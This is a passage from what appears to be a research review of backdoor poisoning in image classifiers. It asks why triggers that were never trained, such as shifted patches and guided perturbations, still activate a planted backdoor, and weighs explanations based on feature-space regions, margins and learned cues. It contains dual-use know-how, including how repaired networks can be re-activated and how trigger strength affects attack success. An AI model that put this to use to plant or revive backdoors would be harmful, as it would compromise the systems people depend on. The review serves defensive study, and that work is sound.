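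No published experiment appears to vary width, depth, regularization or parameter count and then measure how many triggers a working network responds to that it was not trained on. Feng and colleagues come closest with a comparison of two ResNets, but they still consider it unclear which properties of a network's features let unseen triggers work.

An experiment could test this explanation by training one design at several widths on the same data with the same three-by-three trigger, using several random starts at each width. It would then try all 512 black-and-white patches on each network and count how many work for each class, with clean networks of the same widths as controls. Few patches might work on the smallest networks just because those networks had barely learned the trained trigger, so a fair comparison would include only networks in which that trigger works equally often and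 produces similar scores. A second set of networks could keep the width fixed and vary the penalty on large weights.

If spare capacity makes networks accept untrained triggers, the number of working patches should rise with width and fall as the penalty gets stronger. If the extra triggers are behaviour the data don't determine, they should also differ between random starts, and wider clean networks should gain them too, for many different classes. If larger networks instead use their capacity to memorize the exact trigger, the number of working patches should fall as width increases.

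## A shared region in feature space as an explanation

Abad and colleagues propose that the network learns one backdoor, which many patterns can activate. In their account, the feature extractor $\varphi$ maps all of these patterns to one region of feature space, where the final classifier $g$ outputs the target class. If spare capacity were the cause instead, each extra trigger might have its own rule.

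They compare this to a hash function, which turns files of any size into short codes. There are more possible files than codes, so some files must share a code. Cryptographers design hash functions to make two files that share a code practically impossible to find. Neural networks aren't designed that way, so two triggers that look different may well "collide" in feature space.

### The backdoor direction

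To find where the trained trigger sends images, Abad and colleagues take clean images that the network classifies correctly and average their features, which gives $\mu_{\text{clean}}$. They then stamp the trigger on the same images and average again, which gives $\mu_{\text{trig}}$. The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

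In their ResNet-18 networks, $g$ is a single linear layer. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and its score for features $z$ is $w_k\cdot z+b_k$. Moving the features a distance $a$ along $d$ therefore changes the score by $a\,(w_k\cdot d)$. This change was large and positive for the target class and small for the others, so anything that moves the features far enough along $d$ should produce the target class.

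They tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained with a white three-by-three patch as the trigger. They kept the images unchanged and moved only their features along $d$, measuring the distance as a fraction $\alpha$ of the shift that the trigger caused. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at $\alpha=0$ to about 90% at $\alpha=0.6$ and nearly 100% at $\alpha=1$, then stayed there up to $\alpha=1.5$, the largest value they tested.

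Abad and colleagues take the smooth rise as evidence that $d$ represents the backdoor mechanism. However, a linear final layer produces a smooth rise along any direction that favours the target class. If $s$ is the length of the full shift, the odds of the target class $c$ against a rival $k$ are given by

$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_k}=(w_c-w_k)\cdot\varphi(x)+(b_c-b_k)+\alpha s\,(w_c-w_k)\cdot d.$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha$, which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted to a probability. In a clean network, moving the features of a cat toward the average features of an airplane would probably give a similar curve. The test does show that an average taken over many images also works on individual ones, but it uses only the trained trigger.

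A more demanding test is to take the direction away and see whether the backdoor still works. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, computed the same difference of averages inside 33 backdoored networks. They then changed the weight matrices $W$ so that no layer could add anything along that direction:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-dd^{\top}W.$$

The trained triggers' average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One kind of trigger, a faint picture blended over CIFAR-100 images, still worked after the change. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy dropped by 1.5 percentage points. It would have dropped by about ten if the network could no longer recognize the target class at all, so the backdoor direction must be largely separate from whatever the network uses to recognize real images of that class.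 This is good evidence that the trained trigger depends on one direction, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not try alternative triggers on the altered networks.

### Perturbations guided by the direction

Abad and colleagues searched for alternative triggers with an optimizer that altered each image separately, within a limit on how much any pixel could change. The optimizer was set to favor both a high score for the target class and a large movement along $d$. On CIFAR-10, these guided perturbations worked on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the trained trigger and the network design.

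They also ran the search on networks they had already repaired. One repair method, *BAN* (2024), retrains the network while disturbing its neurons with noise. The other, NAD, retrains it to match the internal activity of a clean network. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%.

| Trained trigger | Trained trigger after BAN | Guided perturbations after BAN | Trained trigger after NAD | Guided perturbations after NAD |
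|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs stop the trained trigger from moving inputs into the backdoor region but leave the region in place. That would explain the results in the table, but so would ordinary adversarial weakness, which repairs of this kind are not designed to remove.

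Abad and colleagues' own comparison with a plain search makes the second reading hard to dismiss. The plain search sought only the target class and ignored $d$. With the same limit on pixel changes and 20 steps instead of 200, it did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger tested on ResNet-18, and up to five points better. The guided perturbations did move the features further along $d$, but the search rewarded that movement. They say the guided search ensures that the perturbations use the backdoor, but rewarding movement along $d$ doesn't guarantee that the movement causes the change in the answer.

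What the experiment needs is the same search on matching clean networks, but Abad and colleagues showed those networks only the trained triggers.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched both repaired and clean networks for one small change that, added to images with the trained trigger, would make the network choose the target class. On CIFAR-10 with a relative of ResNet-18, the change worked on 93.9% of images in repaired networks and 85.0% in clean ones. Averaged over four combinations of dataset and network design, the figures were 79.3% and 61.7%. The gap was widest on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 71.0% and 39.8%.

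So a repaired network is easier to mislead than a clean one, which supports the view that part of the backdoor survives. Zhu and colleagues also found that neurons tied to the backdoor generally still responded to triggered images much as they had before the repair. But on CIFAR-10, most of the attack's success also occurs on clean networks. Their 85.0% success rate is within the 74% to 87% range that Abad and colleagues report after BAN, even though one fixed change for all images is harder to find than a separate change for each. The two experiments used different networks and limits, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

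The plain search provides some indirect evidence that the backdoor matters. With a tight limit on pixel changes, it succeeded on 91.5% of TinyImageNet images when the trained trigger was a blended picture, but on only 34.5% when it was a white patch. The two networks had the same design and main task, so a general weakness should have affected them about equally. The search may have been able to exploit the blended-picture backdoor because that trigger, much like the perturbations, is a faint change to every pixel. For the white patch, it isn't clear that the perturbations used the backdoor at all.

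A retraining experiment gives similar evidence. Abad and colleagues retrained the white-patch network for CIFAR-10 on correctly labelled images containing guided perturbations. The perturbations still worked 97.7% of the time, and those found by a new search worked almost as often. They take this to suggest that the backdoor region is broad. But when Qiao and colleagues retrained their networks on generated universal patches, the trained trigger almost stopped working. The universal patches evidently had a lot in common with the trained trigger, but it is much less certain that the per-image perturbations do.

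### The theoretical argument

Abad and colleagues state that they prove alternative triggers to be an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. What they give is an interpretation that rests on several assumptions. Let $d_x$ be the shift that the trigger causes in the features of one image $x$. The target class's score then changes by

$$w_c\cdot d_x=(w_c\cdot d)\,(d\cdot d_x)+\hat w_c\cdot d_x,$$

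where $\hat w_c$ is the part of $w_c$ at right angles to $d$. They assume that most images shift largely along $d$, which makes the first term large. They expect the second term to be small because feature space has so many dimensions. Random vectors in a space of 512 dimensions are indeed nearly perpendicular, but training adjusts $w_c$ and $\varphi$ together, so these vectors are not random.

The last step is that the network is "contractive", meaning it maps a large input space into a smaller feature space, so several different changes to the pixels should produce a shift along $d$. Even if every step holds, it follows only that some other change to the pixels would work. That change may be large or look like the trained trigger, and a fixed version of it may not work on most images.

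They also assume that the network still assigns an image with the trigger to the target class under most small random disturbances. That assumption alone implies countless alternative triggers, but these are all slightly distorted copies of the trained one, so it doesn't explain why triggers that aren't such copies also work.

Another difficulty is that Abad and colleagues define the region in two ways, first as some part of the feature space that $g$ assigns to the target class, and later as all of that space. Under the wider definition, a genuine photograph of an airplane lies in the backdoor region, and a clean network has such a region too. Every working trigger then reaches the region by definition, so no experiment could count against the claim.

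The narrower definition makes the claim testable, though Abad and colleagues don't specify where the smaller region ends. The choice of definition matters for the networks that Li, He and colleagues trained on ten triggers at once. All ten triggers had the same target class, so they shared a region under the wider definition. But their features formed separate clusters, so there may have been ten regions under the narrower one.

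### Counting dimensions

The hash comparison suggests that compression forces different triggers to collide. $\varphi$ reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features. If $\varphi$ were linear, one could change the image in at least $3{,}072-512=2{,}560$ independent directions without changing any feature. A ReLU network is linear over small enough changes, so the same count applies close to almost any image.

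However, the count applies equally to every class in a clean network. It helps to explain why each class contains a vast number of possible images, but it can't explain why small patches lead to one particular class only after poisoning.

Counting dimensions doesn't explain the overlap for small patches. On a given image, a three-by-three colour patch can vary in only 27 directions, while feature space has 512 dimensions, so the number of dimensions doesn't force any two patches to share a point. Yet Qiao and colleagues found such varied sets of triggers for patches of this size.

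A 30-by-30-pixel colour patch has 2,700 numbers, so there would be at least 2,188 independent directions in which the patch could change without changing a single image's 512 features. But a universal trigger has to work on many images. Because $\varphi$ is not linear, the same change to the patch can affect each image's features differently, and keeping the features of six images fixed could impose $6\times512=3{,}072$ conditions, more than the 2,700 numbers in the patch.

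Two triggers need only reach the same region of feature space, not the same point. With ten classes, $g$ gives the target class whenever that class outscores each of the other nine, so only nine score differences matter. For small changes, a patch with 27 numbers can then vary in at least 18 directions without affecting any of these differences on a given image. This makes the compression argument work for small patches, but the argument again applies to clean networks too. It also doesn't establish how far a patch can move in those directions before the differences start to change, so the patches it guarantees may all look alike.

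The explanation therefore depends on how $\varphi$ responds to different patches. In the earlier example, a linear rule accepts 46 of the 512 black-and-white patches. Suppose that $\varphi$ computes the sum $w\cdot t$ and that $d$ is the direction in which this sum increases. All 46 patches then move the features far enough along $d$ to produce the target class, and they share a region in a meaningful sense. But the region doesn't explain why there are 46 of them, because that number depends on the threshold and on the sum that $\varphi$ has learned to compute. If $\varphi$ responded only to the exact trained patch, the network could have the same region and the same $d$, but no other patch would trigger the backdoor.

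The shared-region account explains more of the behavior of Sun and colleagues' AlexNet classifiers, because poisoning left their $\varphi$ unchanged. In most backdoored networks, poisoning also changes $\varphi$, so the account must include a description of what $\varphi$ learns.

### Whether backdoor features separate from ordinary ones

If a backdoor has its own region of feature space, its features should be distinguishable from ordinary ones. According to *BAN*, all defences that work in feature space depend on this. *UNIT* (2024) compared the activations of ResNet-18 networks on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, across many kinds of trigger. It found that the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most to the networks' answers on triggered images had very different activations on the two sets. We would expect some difference, because this selection favoured neurons that respond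 to the trigger.

Two trigger-inversion methods use the separation directly. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* introduces FeatureRE, which searches for a small set of inner features and a value for each. A mask $m$ marks the chosen features and $v$ holds their values. The search wants

$$g\big((1-m)\cdot\varphi(x)+m\cdot v\big)=c$$

for most clean images $x$, so that the chosen features produce the target class whatever the others are. It also requires some modest alteration of real images to produce those values, because otherwise it might find features that no image could have.

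The paper describes backdoor features as orthogonal to the rest. In one sense they have to be, because vectors that use different neurons are always at right angles. The substantial claim is that the backdoor features override the others. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *UNICORN*, a later method from the same group, on a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger. They kept the backdoor features from triggered images and replaced the remaining features with those of 100 random clean images. The network still gave the target class 95.3% of the time.

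As a control, Wang, Mei and colleagues ran their full search on 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks and found a trigger that worked more than 90% of the time in only one of them. With the same threshold, the search flagged 19 of 20 networks backdoored with a patch trigger. FeatureRE also flagged one clean network in 20, but it first filtered out natural universal patterns using the feature comparison of Liu and colleagues. Its low false-positive rate therefore doesn't show that clean networks lack features that override the others.

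The separation depends on the layer. FeatureRE classified about 95% of networks correctly when it searched the features after the last convolutional layer, but 86.5% when it searched those after the ninth. The backdoor seems to become more distinct in later layers, so two triggers may activate different features at first and the same features later.

Separation isn't essential to a backdoor either. The FeatureRE paper trained some networks with an added penalty that discouraged it. The trained trigger still worked 93.7% of the time, but FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, so networks appear to separate the two kinds of feature partly because it helps them both classify clean images and respond to the trigger.

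Wang, Mei and colleagues compared the features produced by trained triggers with those produced by the alternative triggers they recovered. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the method's default settings, the similarity was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for warping, 0.72 for a photo filter and 0.69 for a reduction in colour depth. These figures support a shared region. But the recovered patches often resembled the trained ones in position and colour, so we would expect their features to be similar. Genuine images of the target class might also have features similar to the trained trigger's, but the paper doesn't report that similarity.

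### Whether different triggers take the same route

Adversarial perturbations give another way to look for a shared route, because they might lead to the backdoor even when they aren't aimed at any class. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that in backdoored networks, but not clean ones, perturbed images tended to be classified as the target class and had features closely resembling those of triggered images. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same pattern and suggests that perturbed and triggered images activate the same neurons.

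Abad and colleagues found no such drift on CIFAR-10, where the target class was among the least common results. They infer that the backdoor region is far from most images. Karayalçin and colleagues saw a drift on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was weak or absent for most triggers. Differences in training may explain the disagreement, but nobody has isolated the cause.

Karayalçin and colleagues also tracked the perturbed images' features through the layers. When the trained trigger was a slight warping or a reduction in colour depth, perturbations that reached the target class moved the features along the backdoor direction from the middle layers onward. When the trained trigger was a patch, the perturbations did this only in the last layers, and more weakly. By then the network has nearly computed its prediction, so any images it will assign to the target class would have somewhat similar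 features. Abad and colleagues measured features only just before the last layer, so their alignment figures can't distinguish triggers that activate the same backdoor from triggers that only lead to the same predicted class.

The limit on pixel changes may partly explain the result for patches, because a faint perturbation can't easily imitate a bright square. An opaque alternative patch might behave differently. In the neuron-removal tests in *Neural Cleanse*, the recovered and trained triggers relied on the same neurons in the traffic-sign network but partly on different ones in a face network. The face-network result is hard to reconcile with a single narrow region.

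The removal method of Karayalçin and colleagues would allow a direct test of whether the triggers share a region. One would compute $d$ at a middle layer from the trained trigger alone, in a network with many known universal triggers, such as the patches Qiao and colleagues generated. If the triggers share a region, patches that look nothing like the trained one should still move the features along $d$, and by more than genuine images of the target class do. Removing $d$ from the weights should then disable all the patches, while the network continues to recognize the target class. If each patch has its own rule, removing $d$ should disable the trained trigger and its near copies but leave many of the others working. A new search for triggers in the altered network, with a matching clean network as the baseline, would show whether any other route to the backdoor remained.

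## The margin around the trained trigger as an explanation

A shared region of feature space can explain why many triggers work only if the region is large enough. Its size may depend on the margin, which is the difference between the target class's score and the next-highest class score. Class scores change gradually as an image changes, so if a triggered image has a large margin, slightly different images must also be classified as the target class. If poisoning gives triggered images very large margins, patterns that differ more from the trained trigger should also work.

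### How much change a margin allows

Suppose that no class score changes by more than $L$ when the input moves a distance of 1. Mathematicians call such a score Lipschitz and call $L$ its Lipschitz constant. If the target class leads by $\gamma$ and the input then moves a distance $D$, the target's score falls by at most $LD$ and a rival's rises by at most $LD$. The lead shrinks by at most $2LD$, so the network must still choose the target class whenever

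$$D<\frac{\gamma}{2L}.$$

With a lead of 4 and $L=1$, every input within a distance of 2 gets the same answer. The argument holds for distances between images and between points in feature space.

This bound is only a guaranteed minimum, and working patterns can lie well beyond it. In the linear rule from the section on non-convexity, the trained pattern scored 9 against a threshold of 4, a margin of 5. The smallest change that uses up this margin is fading each of the nine pixels by 5/9, a distance of about 1.7. But a patch with two flipped pixels is 2.8 away and still works, because flipping two pixels lowers the sum less per unit of distance than fading all nine does.

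The difference between random and worst-case changes grows with the size of the patch. If the score is a linear function of $n$ numbers, a change in a random direction typically moves it about $1/\sqrt n$ times as much as the most damaging change of the same length. A 30-by-30 colour patch has 2,700 numbers, so the most damaging change moves the score about 52 times as much as a typical random one. A trigger can therefore tolerate many changes even if a carefully chosen one of the same length would make it fail.

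### The trigger effective radius

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, measure the distance from a trained trigger to the nearest pattern that fails. They take an image $x'$ that carries the trigger and look for the smallest change $\varepsilon$, restricted to the trigger's own pixels, that alters the network's answer:

$$r_t^{x'}=\min\big\{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert:\ \arg\max f(x'+\varepsilon)\neq\arg\max f(x')\big\}.$$

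The average of this distance over many images is the trigger effective radius.

They connect the radius to the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the network's output changes near a given input:

$$K(x')=\sup_{x''\text{ near }x'}\frac{\lVert f(x'')-f(x')\rVert}{\lVert x''-x'\rVert}.$$

Here $f$ gives the probability of each class. If the target class has a probability close to 1 on a triggered image, that probability must fall to 1/2 or lower before the prediction can change, so the radius is at least about $1/(2K)$. A gentle slope therefore guarantees a large radius only when the prediction is confident. Zhu, Tang and colleagues point out that some backdoors produce the target class with low confidence, and these can have a small radius without a steep slope.

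For the simple BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the researchers found that the trigger's radius, the change needed to break the backdoor, was much larger than the change needed to make the network misclassify an ordinary image. They attribute this to the trigger's simplicity and conclude that a wide range of variations can activate the same backdoor.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues then tested whether the radius affects trigger inversion. For each of ten kinds of backdoor, they trained ten backdoored and ten clean networks and measured how well *Neural Cleanse* told them apart. Detection was better for backdoors with a wider radius, and radius accounted for 60% of the variation in detection among the ten kinds ($r^2=0.60$). That figure should be read with some caution because the ten kinds included slight warping, which affects the whole image. *Neural Cleanse* looks for a small patch, so it would probably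 detect warping poorly whatever its radius.

Their explanation is that if the working patterns around the trigger cover a wide area, a search can reach that area from more starting points and is less likely to jump over it with a step of ordinary size.

They prove a version of this for a loss that depends on one variable and consists of straight pieces. The proof treats the search as a series of random jumps, in which the chance of landing on a piece is proportional to its length. A simplified form has just two states, inside and outside the region around the best trigger. Suppose the search starts inside with probability $q$, enters from outside with probability $p$ at each step, and never leaves. After $n$ steps it is inside with probability

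$$1-(1-q)(1-p)^n.$$

With $q=0.01$, $p=0.02$ and 100 steps, this comes to 87%. If the region is a tenth as wide, both probabilities shrink tenfold and the result is 18%.

This is a rough analogy, because real searches adjust at least 27 numbers and follow the gradient. A second theorem covers many dimensions and shows that gradient descent converges faster where the local Lipschitz constant is lower. However, it assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be zero only where the loss is at its minimum. This rules out inferior local optima, but Guo and colleagues found that real searches do get stuck in them.

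Neither theorem gives the number of triggers, but a wide radius could help explain why repeated searches return different ones. Each search can stop soon after it enters the region where triggers work, perhaps well before it reaches the trained trigger.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues also show that training can narrow the accepted range while the trained trigger keeps working, so a backdoor doesn't need a wide margin, though poisoning commonly produces one. Searches of the narrowed networks recovered patterns that worked almost as often on clean networks, which suggests that these patterns were natural triggers. This is some evidence that the patterns searches usually find come from the wide margin. But the theory also predicts that a search will miss a narrow region, so other triggers could have remained there undetected.

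### Where tolerance ends

A backdoor can be sensitive to where its trigger appears. Li, Zhai and colleagues trained a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a three-by-three black-and-grey patch in a fixed corner. Moving the patch by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Even this short move changes the pixel values a lot, because a sideways shift of two pixels leaves only three of the nine original positions covered, and a shift of three leaves none.

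The grey pixels had a brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Lowering the brightness made the success rate fall sharply, but raising it, even to 255, did not reduce it. This looks more like the effect of a linear rule, which accepts everything on one side of a boundary, including patterns stronger than the trained one. If the working patterns formed a ball around the trained trigger, equal changes in either direction should have had similar effects.

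*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), by the same group, reports further tests. Shrinking the test image by two pixels and padding it at random reduced the patch's success rate to 22.7% in the VGG-19 and 14.9% in the ResNet-34. Flipping the image left to right reduced it to about 1%. But a different backdoor with a symmetrical trigger still worked 95.7% and 98.8% of the time after flipping. The failures therefore seem to come from the change to the trigger, not to the rest of the picture.

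Some changes to the whole image also weaken the trigger. Zhu, Tang and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 in which an ordinary patch worked 70.0% of the time under the mildest contrast change and 6.9% under the most severe. Brightness changes did less damage, and the patch still worked between 74.6% and 91.2% of the time. A network with a narrower effective radius gave broadly similar results, and did better under the contrast changes. The effective radius depends on the single most damaging change to the trigger's pixels, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of changes that occur in practice.

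Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the most systematic measurements in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They trained networks on triggers of different strengths and tested each network at every strength, using seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. The table shows success rates for a square patch on CIFAR-10, in ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoning. At an opacity of 1.0, the patch completely covers the image beneath it.

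| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.7 | 20.8% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

A rate near 10% means the trigger had no effect, because these figures appear to include test images already in the target class.

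Networks trained on a faint patch also responded to stronger ones, but networks trained on a strong patch often ignored faint ones. The boundary appears to lie near half the training opacity. Interpolating between the tested values puts the 50% success point at about 0.31, 0.39 and 0.51 for networks trained at opacities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. For networks trained at full opacity, this point falls between 0.46 and 0.57 on all four datasets.

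We would expect a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both clean and stamped images to place it halfway between them. A boundary at that point is therefore good evidence for the margin explanation, at least for changes in a trigger's strength. It also means that the tolerance scales with the strength of the trained trigger, since a stronger trigger is farther from the boundary.

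Measurements inside the networks are consistent with this explanation. Lin and colleagues identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor. When the test patch was more opaque, these neurons' activations on triggered images were easier to tell apart from their activations on clean images. The explanation also held when Lin and colleagues replaced the networks' ReLU activation functions with smooth sigmoid functions.

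Making a patch larger is less reliable than making it more opaque. Lin and colleagues trained a network on 128-pixel-wide photographs of faces, using a flower patch 8 pixels wide as the trigger. The patch worked 99.5% of the time when they enlarged it to 10 pixels, 37.2% at 12 pixels and 29.1% at 24. The last figure is about the rate for a trigger with no effect on this dataset. A cartoon character patch that was also 8 pixels wide in training still worked 99.6% of the time at 24 pixels.

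The researchers think a network's response to an enlarged trigger depends on how much the large and small patches overlap. An enlarged ring mostly misses the pixels of the original ring, while an enlarged fan-shaped flower covers more of the same area. Networks trained on the 8-pixel ring responded to the 14-pixel ring 45.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the same test with the flower. A larger patch is therefore a stronger trigger only if it preserves enough of the pattern the network learned.

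With warping, the response rate fell and then rose again as the trigger got stronger. A face network trained with a warping strength of 0.4 responded 98.9% of the time at 0.6, 44.4% at 1.0 and 85.4% at 1.6. Lin and colleagues attribute these swings to the periodic way the warp distorts an image, and note that results for weak triggers can also fluctuate because training is unstable. With a threshold of 80%, the working strengths fall into two separate ranges rather than the one that a single margin around the trained trigger would give, though other kinds of warp might connect them.

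### A test with patterns absent from training

A brighter or larger patch is still recognizably the trained trigger. Feng and colleagues apply the margin argument to a wider range of patterns by measuring distances in feature space. Their condition for new triggers to work is

$$r+3C\eta<\frac{\gamma}{2L}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $r$ is the spread of the trained trigger's features. At least a share $1-\delta$ of triggered images have features within this distance of the average.
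- $\gamma$ is the lead of the target class at that average point.
- $L$ is the fastest rate at which any class score can change as the features change.
- $\eta$ is the greatest distance allowed between the numbers that describe a new trigger and those that describe the trained one.
- $C$ is the fastest rate at which the features can change as those numbers change.

If the condition holds, every trigger within distance $\eta$ works on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images. For example, if $L=1$, $\gamma=4$, $r=0.8$ and $C=2$, the right-hand side is 2, so $0.8+6\eta$ must be less than 2, which means $\eta$ must be below 0.2.

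The factor of 3 arises because Feng and colleagues bound the distance from the old average indirectly, by way of the new one. A new trigger moves each image's features by at most $C\eta$, so it also moves their average by at most $C\eta$. The features therefore lie within $r+2C\eta$ of the new average, and adding the distance between the two averages gives $r+3C\eta$.

A more direct argument gives a better bound. Most images start within $r$ of the old average and move by at most $C\eta$, so they end within $r+C\eta$ of it. It is therefore enough that $r+C\eta<\gamma/(2L)$. In the example, this condition allows any $\eta$ below 0.6, which is three times the original limit.

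Even this better condition is sufficient but not necessary, because $L$ and $C$ describe the fastest possible change and most changes to a trigger will have a smaller effect. Feng and colleagues use $L$ to interpret the geometry but don't estimate a global value for it, so their experiments test the general idea and not the inequality itself.

In Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, random variants along the chosen directions worked 75.0% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the trained trigger and 10.1%, which is chance level, for variants in other directions. When they kept only the variants whose features stayed close to those of the trained trigger, the rate rose from 75.0% to 93.5%.

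This rise is the most informative part because both groups were sampled randomly and differed mainly in how close their features were to the trained trigger's. The researchers also measured closeness on a separate network, so they weren't simply selecting the variants that worked best on the network under test. They conclude that pixel similarity is "neither required nor sufficient" for a variant to work.

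Either a margin in feature space or a shared feature region with no particular margin could explain this result. One could distinguish them by plotting each variant's success rate against its feature distance from the trained trigger. If the margin sets the limit, the success rate should start to fall at greater distances in networks where the target class has a larger lead over the other classes.

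An ordinary trigger may also lack the trained trigger's wide margin. Feng and colleagues optimized their trigger so that its features would be tightly grouped and far from the boundary, and they say that poisoning does not always produce these properties. They analyze what follows from a wide margin, but because they leave out the non-convex dynamics of training, they don't explain when an ordinary trigger would get one.

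### Triggers far from the trained one

A margin measured in pixels can't explain the most distant triggers. A ball around Qiao and colleagues' checkerboard large enough to include its colour-swapped version would contain every possible three-by-three patch. But many patches failed to trigger the backdoor when they made their generator spread its output too widely.

If the network ignores one-pixel shifts, a wide margin might cover the smaller difference that remains, but only because its training and design already made the shifted patches similar.

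The same problem arises in feature space. The Lipschitz bound limits how far features can move when the pixels change, but it sets no minimum, so two very different patches could have almost identical features or completely different ones. If a patch far from the trained trigger in pixel space has similar features, the margin helps explain why it works, but the similarity itself is due to the feature extractor $\varphi$.

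The margin explanation accounts for triggers that work better than the trained one, such as Sun and colleagues' hand-picked patches, provided the accepted region is one-sided. A trained trigger doesn't have to be at the centre of that region, and a pattern farther from the boundary can work on more images.

A difference in margin could also explain the result of Wang and colleagues' neuron-removal experiment, in which removing neurons from one face network disabled the recovered trigger while the original still worked. The two triggers may have used partly different neurons, or the original may have had a large enough margin to work even after losing neurons that both used. Measuring each trigger's margin before and after the removal would help distinguish these explanations.

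A direct test would compare networks that have the same design, trained trigger and success rate for that trigger, but different effective radii. Searches might miss triggers in the networks with smaller radii, so testing a fixed list would be better, such as all 512 black-and-white three-by-three patches. If the margin explains the extra triggers, fewer patches should work as the radius shrinks, and those whose features are farthest from the trained trigger's should generally fail first. If distant patches keep working after close copies of the trained trigger have stopped, the margin around that trigger can't be the reason they work.

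## How training on poisoned data may produce extra triggers

Training rewards a network for separating images that contain the trigger from clean ones, but the network can do this without using the whole trigger. Suppose the trigger is a red square with a blue dot, and no clean photograph has such a strong red in that corner. A network that responds only to strong red in that corner separates the two kinds of image perfectly, so any sufficiently red patch there activates the backdoor, with or without the dot. On this explanation, the extra triggers are the patterns that share the cue the network learned.

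A network that learns only part of its trigger can respond to many patterns. Suppose a network is trained on a three-by-three black-and-white patch but checks only two of the nine pixels, because pure white next to pure black is already rare in photographs. The other seven pixels can be either colour, so $2^7=128$ of the 512 possible patches work, including one that differs from the trained patch at all seven. A network that checks for sharp contrast between neighbouring pixels, regardless of which is lighter, would respond to both Qiao and colleagues' checkerboard and its colour-swapped version.

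We would expect such cues to produce the coloured spots that Sun and colleagues found, and the straight edges that appeared when their trigger was black and white. Some of the patches that activated the backdoor were a single colour, so colour alone was enough in those networks.

### What stamped images share with real ones

Harikumar and colleagues propose that training searches for a pattern that stamped images share with real images of the target class, because both carry the same label. The two groups are far apart, and the network has to interpolate between them in its inner features. The researchers think the resulting set of inputs can have many modes, or separate concentrations, which would explain the clusters of patches they found.

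They offer this as an interpretation and don't test it. They did, however, run their search on both poisoned and clean networks and measure the entropy of the predicted classes. Entropy is 0 if every stamped image gets the same class and about 3.32 if the predictions spread evenly over ten classes. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 3.00 in clean networks and 0.002 in poisoned ones. Poisoning clearly made a difference, although the search may have been too weak to find the universal patches that Tao, Wang and colleagues later found in clean CIFAR-10 networks.

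There is some evidence that training does not find a pattern common to stamped images and real images of the target class. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the features just before the last layer of a poisoned CIFAR-10 network. Along the direction in which the features varied most, stamped images mostly lay on one side and real images of the target class on the other. If training had found such a pattern, we would expect the two groups to be closer together by that layer. Karayalçin and colleagues removed the backdoor direction with little effect on the recognition of clean images, which also suggests that the network learns the trigger separately.

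The separation may depend on whether the network was pretrained, though. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used t-SNE to map the features of two poisoned ResNet-18 networks in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. Stamped images formed a fairly isolated group in the pretrained network but looked heavily mixed with clean images in the one trained from scratch. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from t-SNE maps.

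One could test Harikumar and colleagues' explanation by planting the same trigger in two sets of networks, with "airplane" as the target class in one set and "frog" in the other. The extra triggers should differ between the two sets if they come from a compromise with real images, but should be much the same if they come from a cue in the trigger alone.

### How a small network learns a trigger

Li and Liu also analyse the learning process mathematically. In their model, there are two classes and each image consists of separate patches. One patch carries one of $K$ class features, and its sign gives the class. Stamping an image replaces a background patch with the trigger $v$, which is at right angles to every class feature. The network has one layer of trainable filters $w_c$, and its score is

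$$F(x)=\sum_c\sum_p\phi(w_c\cdot x^p),$$

where $x^p$ is the $p$-th patch. The function $\phi$ is nearly flat around zero and rises steadily further out, so a filter learns a pattern slowly until it matches that pattern fairly well.

Gradient descent strengthens the filters' response to the trigger and to the class features at the same time, which Li and Liu compare to a race. Let $n$ be the number of training images and $n_p$ the much smaller number of poisoned ones. Early in training, the times needed to learn the trigger and a class feature $u$ are roughly proportional to

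$$T_v\propto\frac{n}{n_p\lVert v\rVert^3},\qquad T_u\propto\frac{K}{\lVert u\rVert^3}.$$

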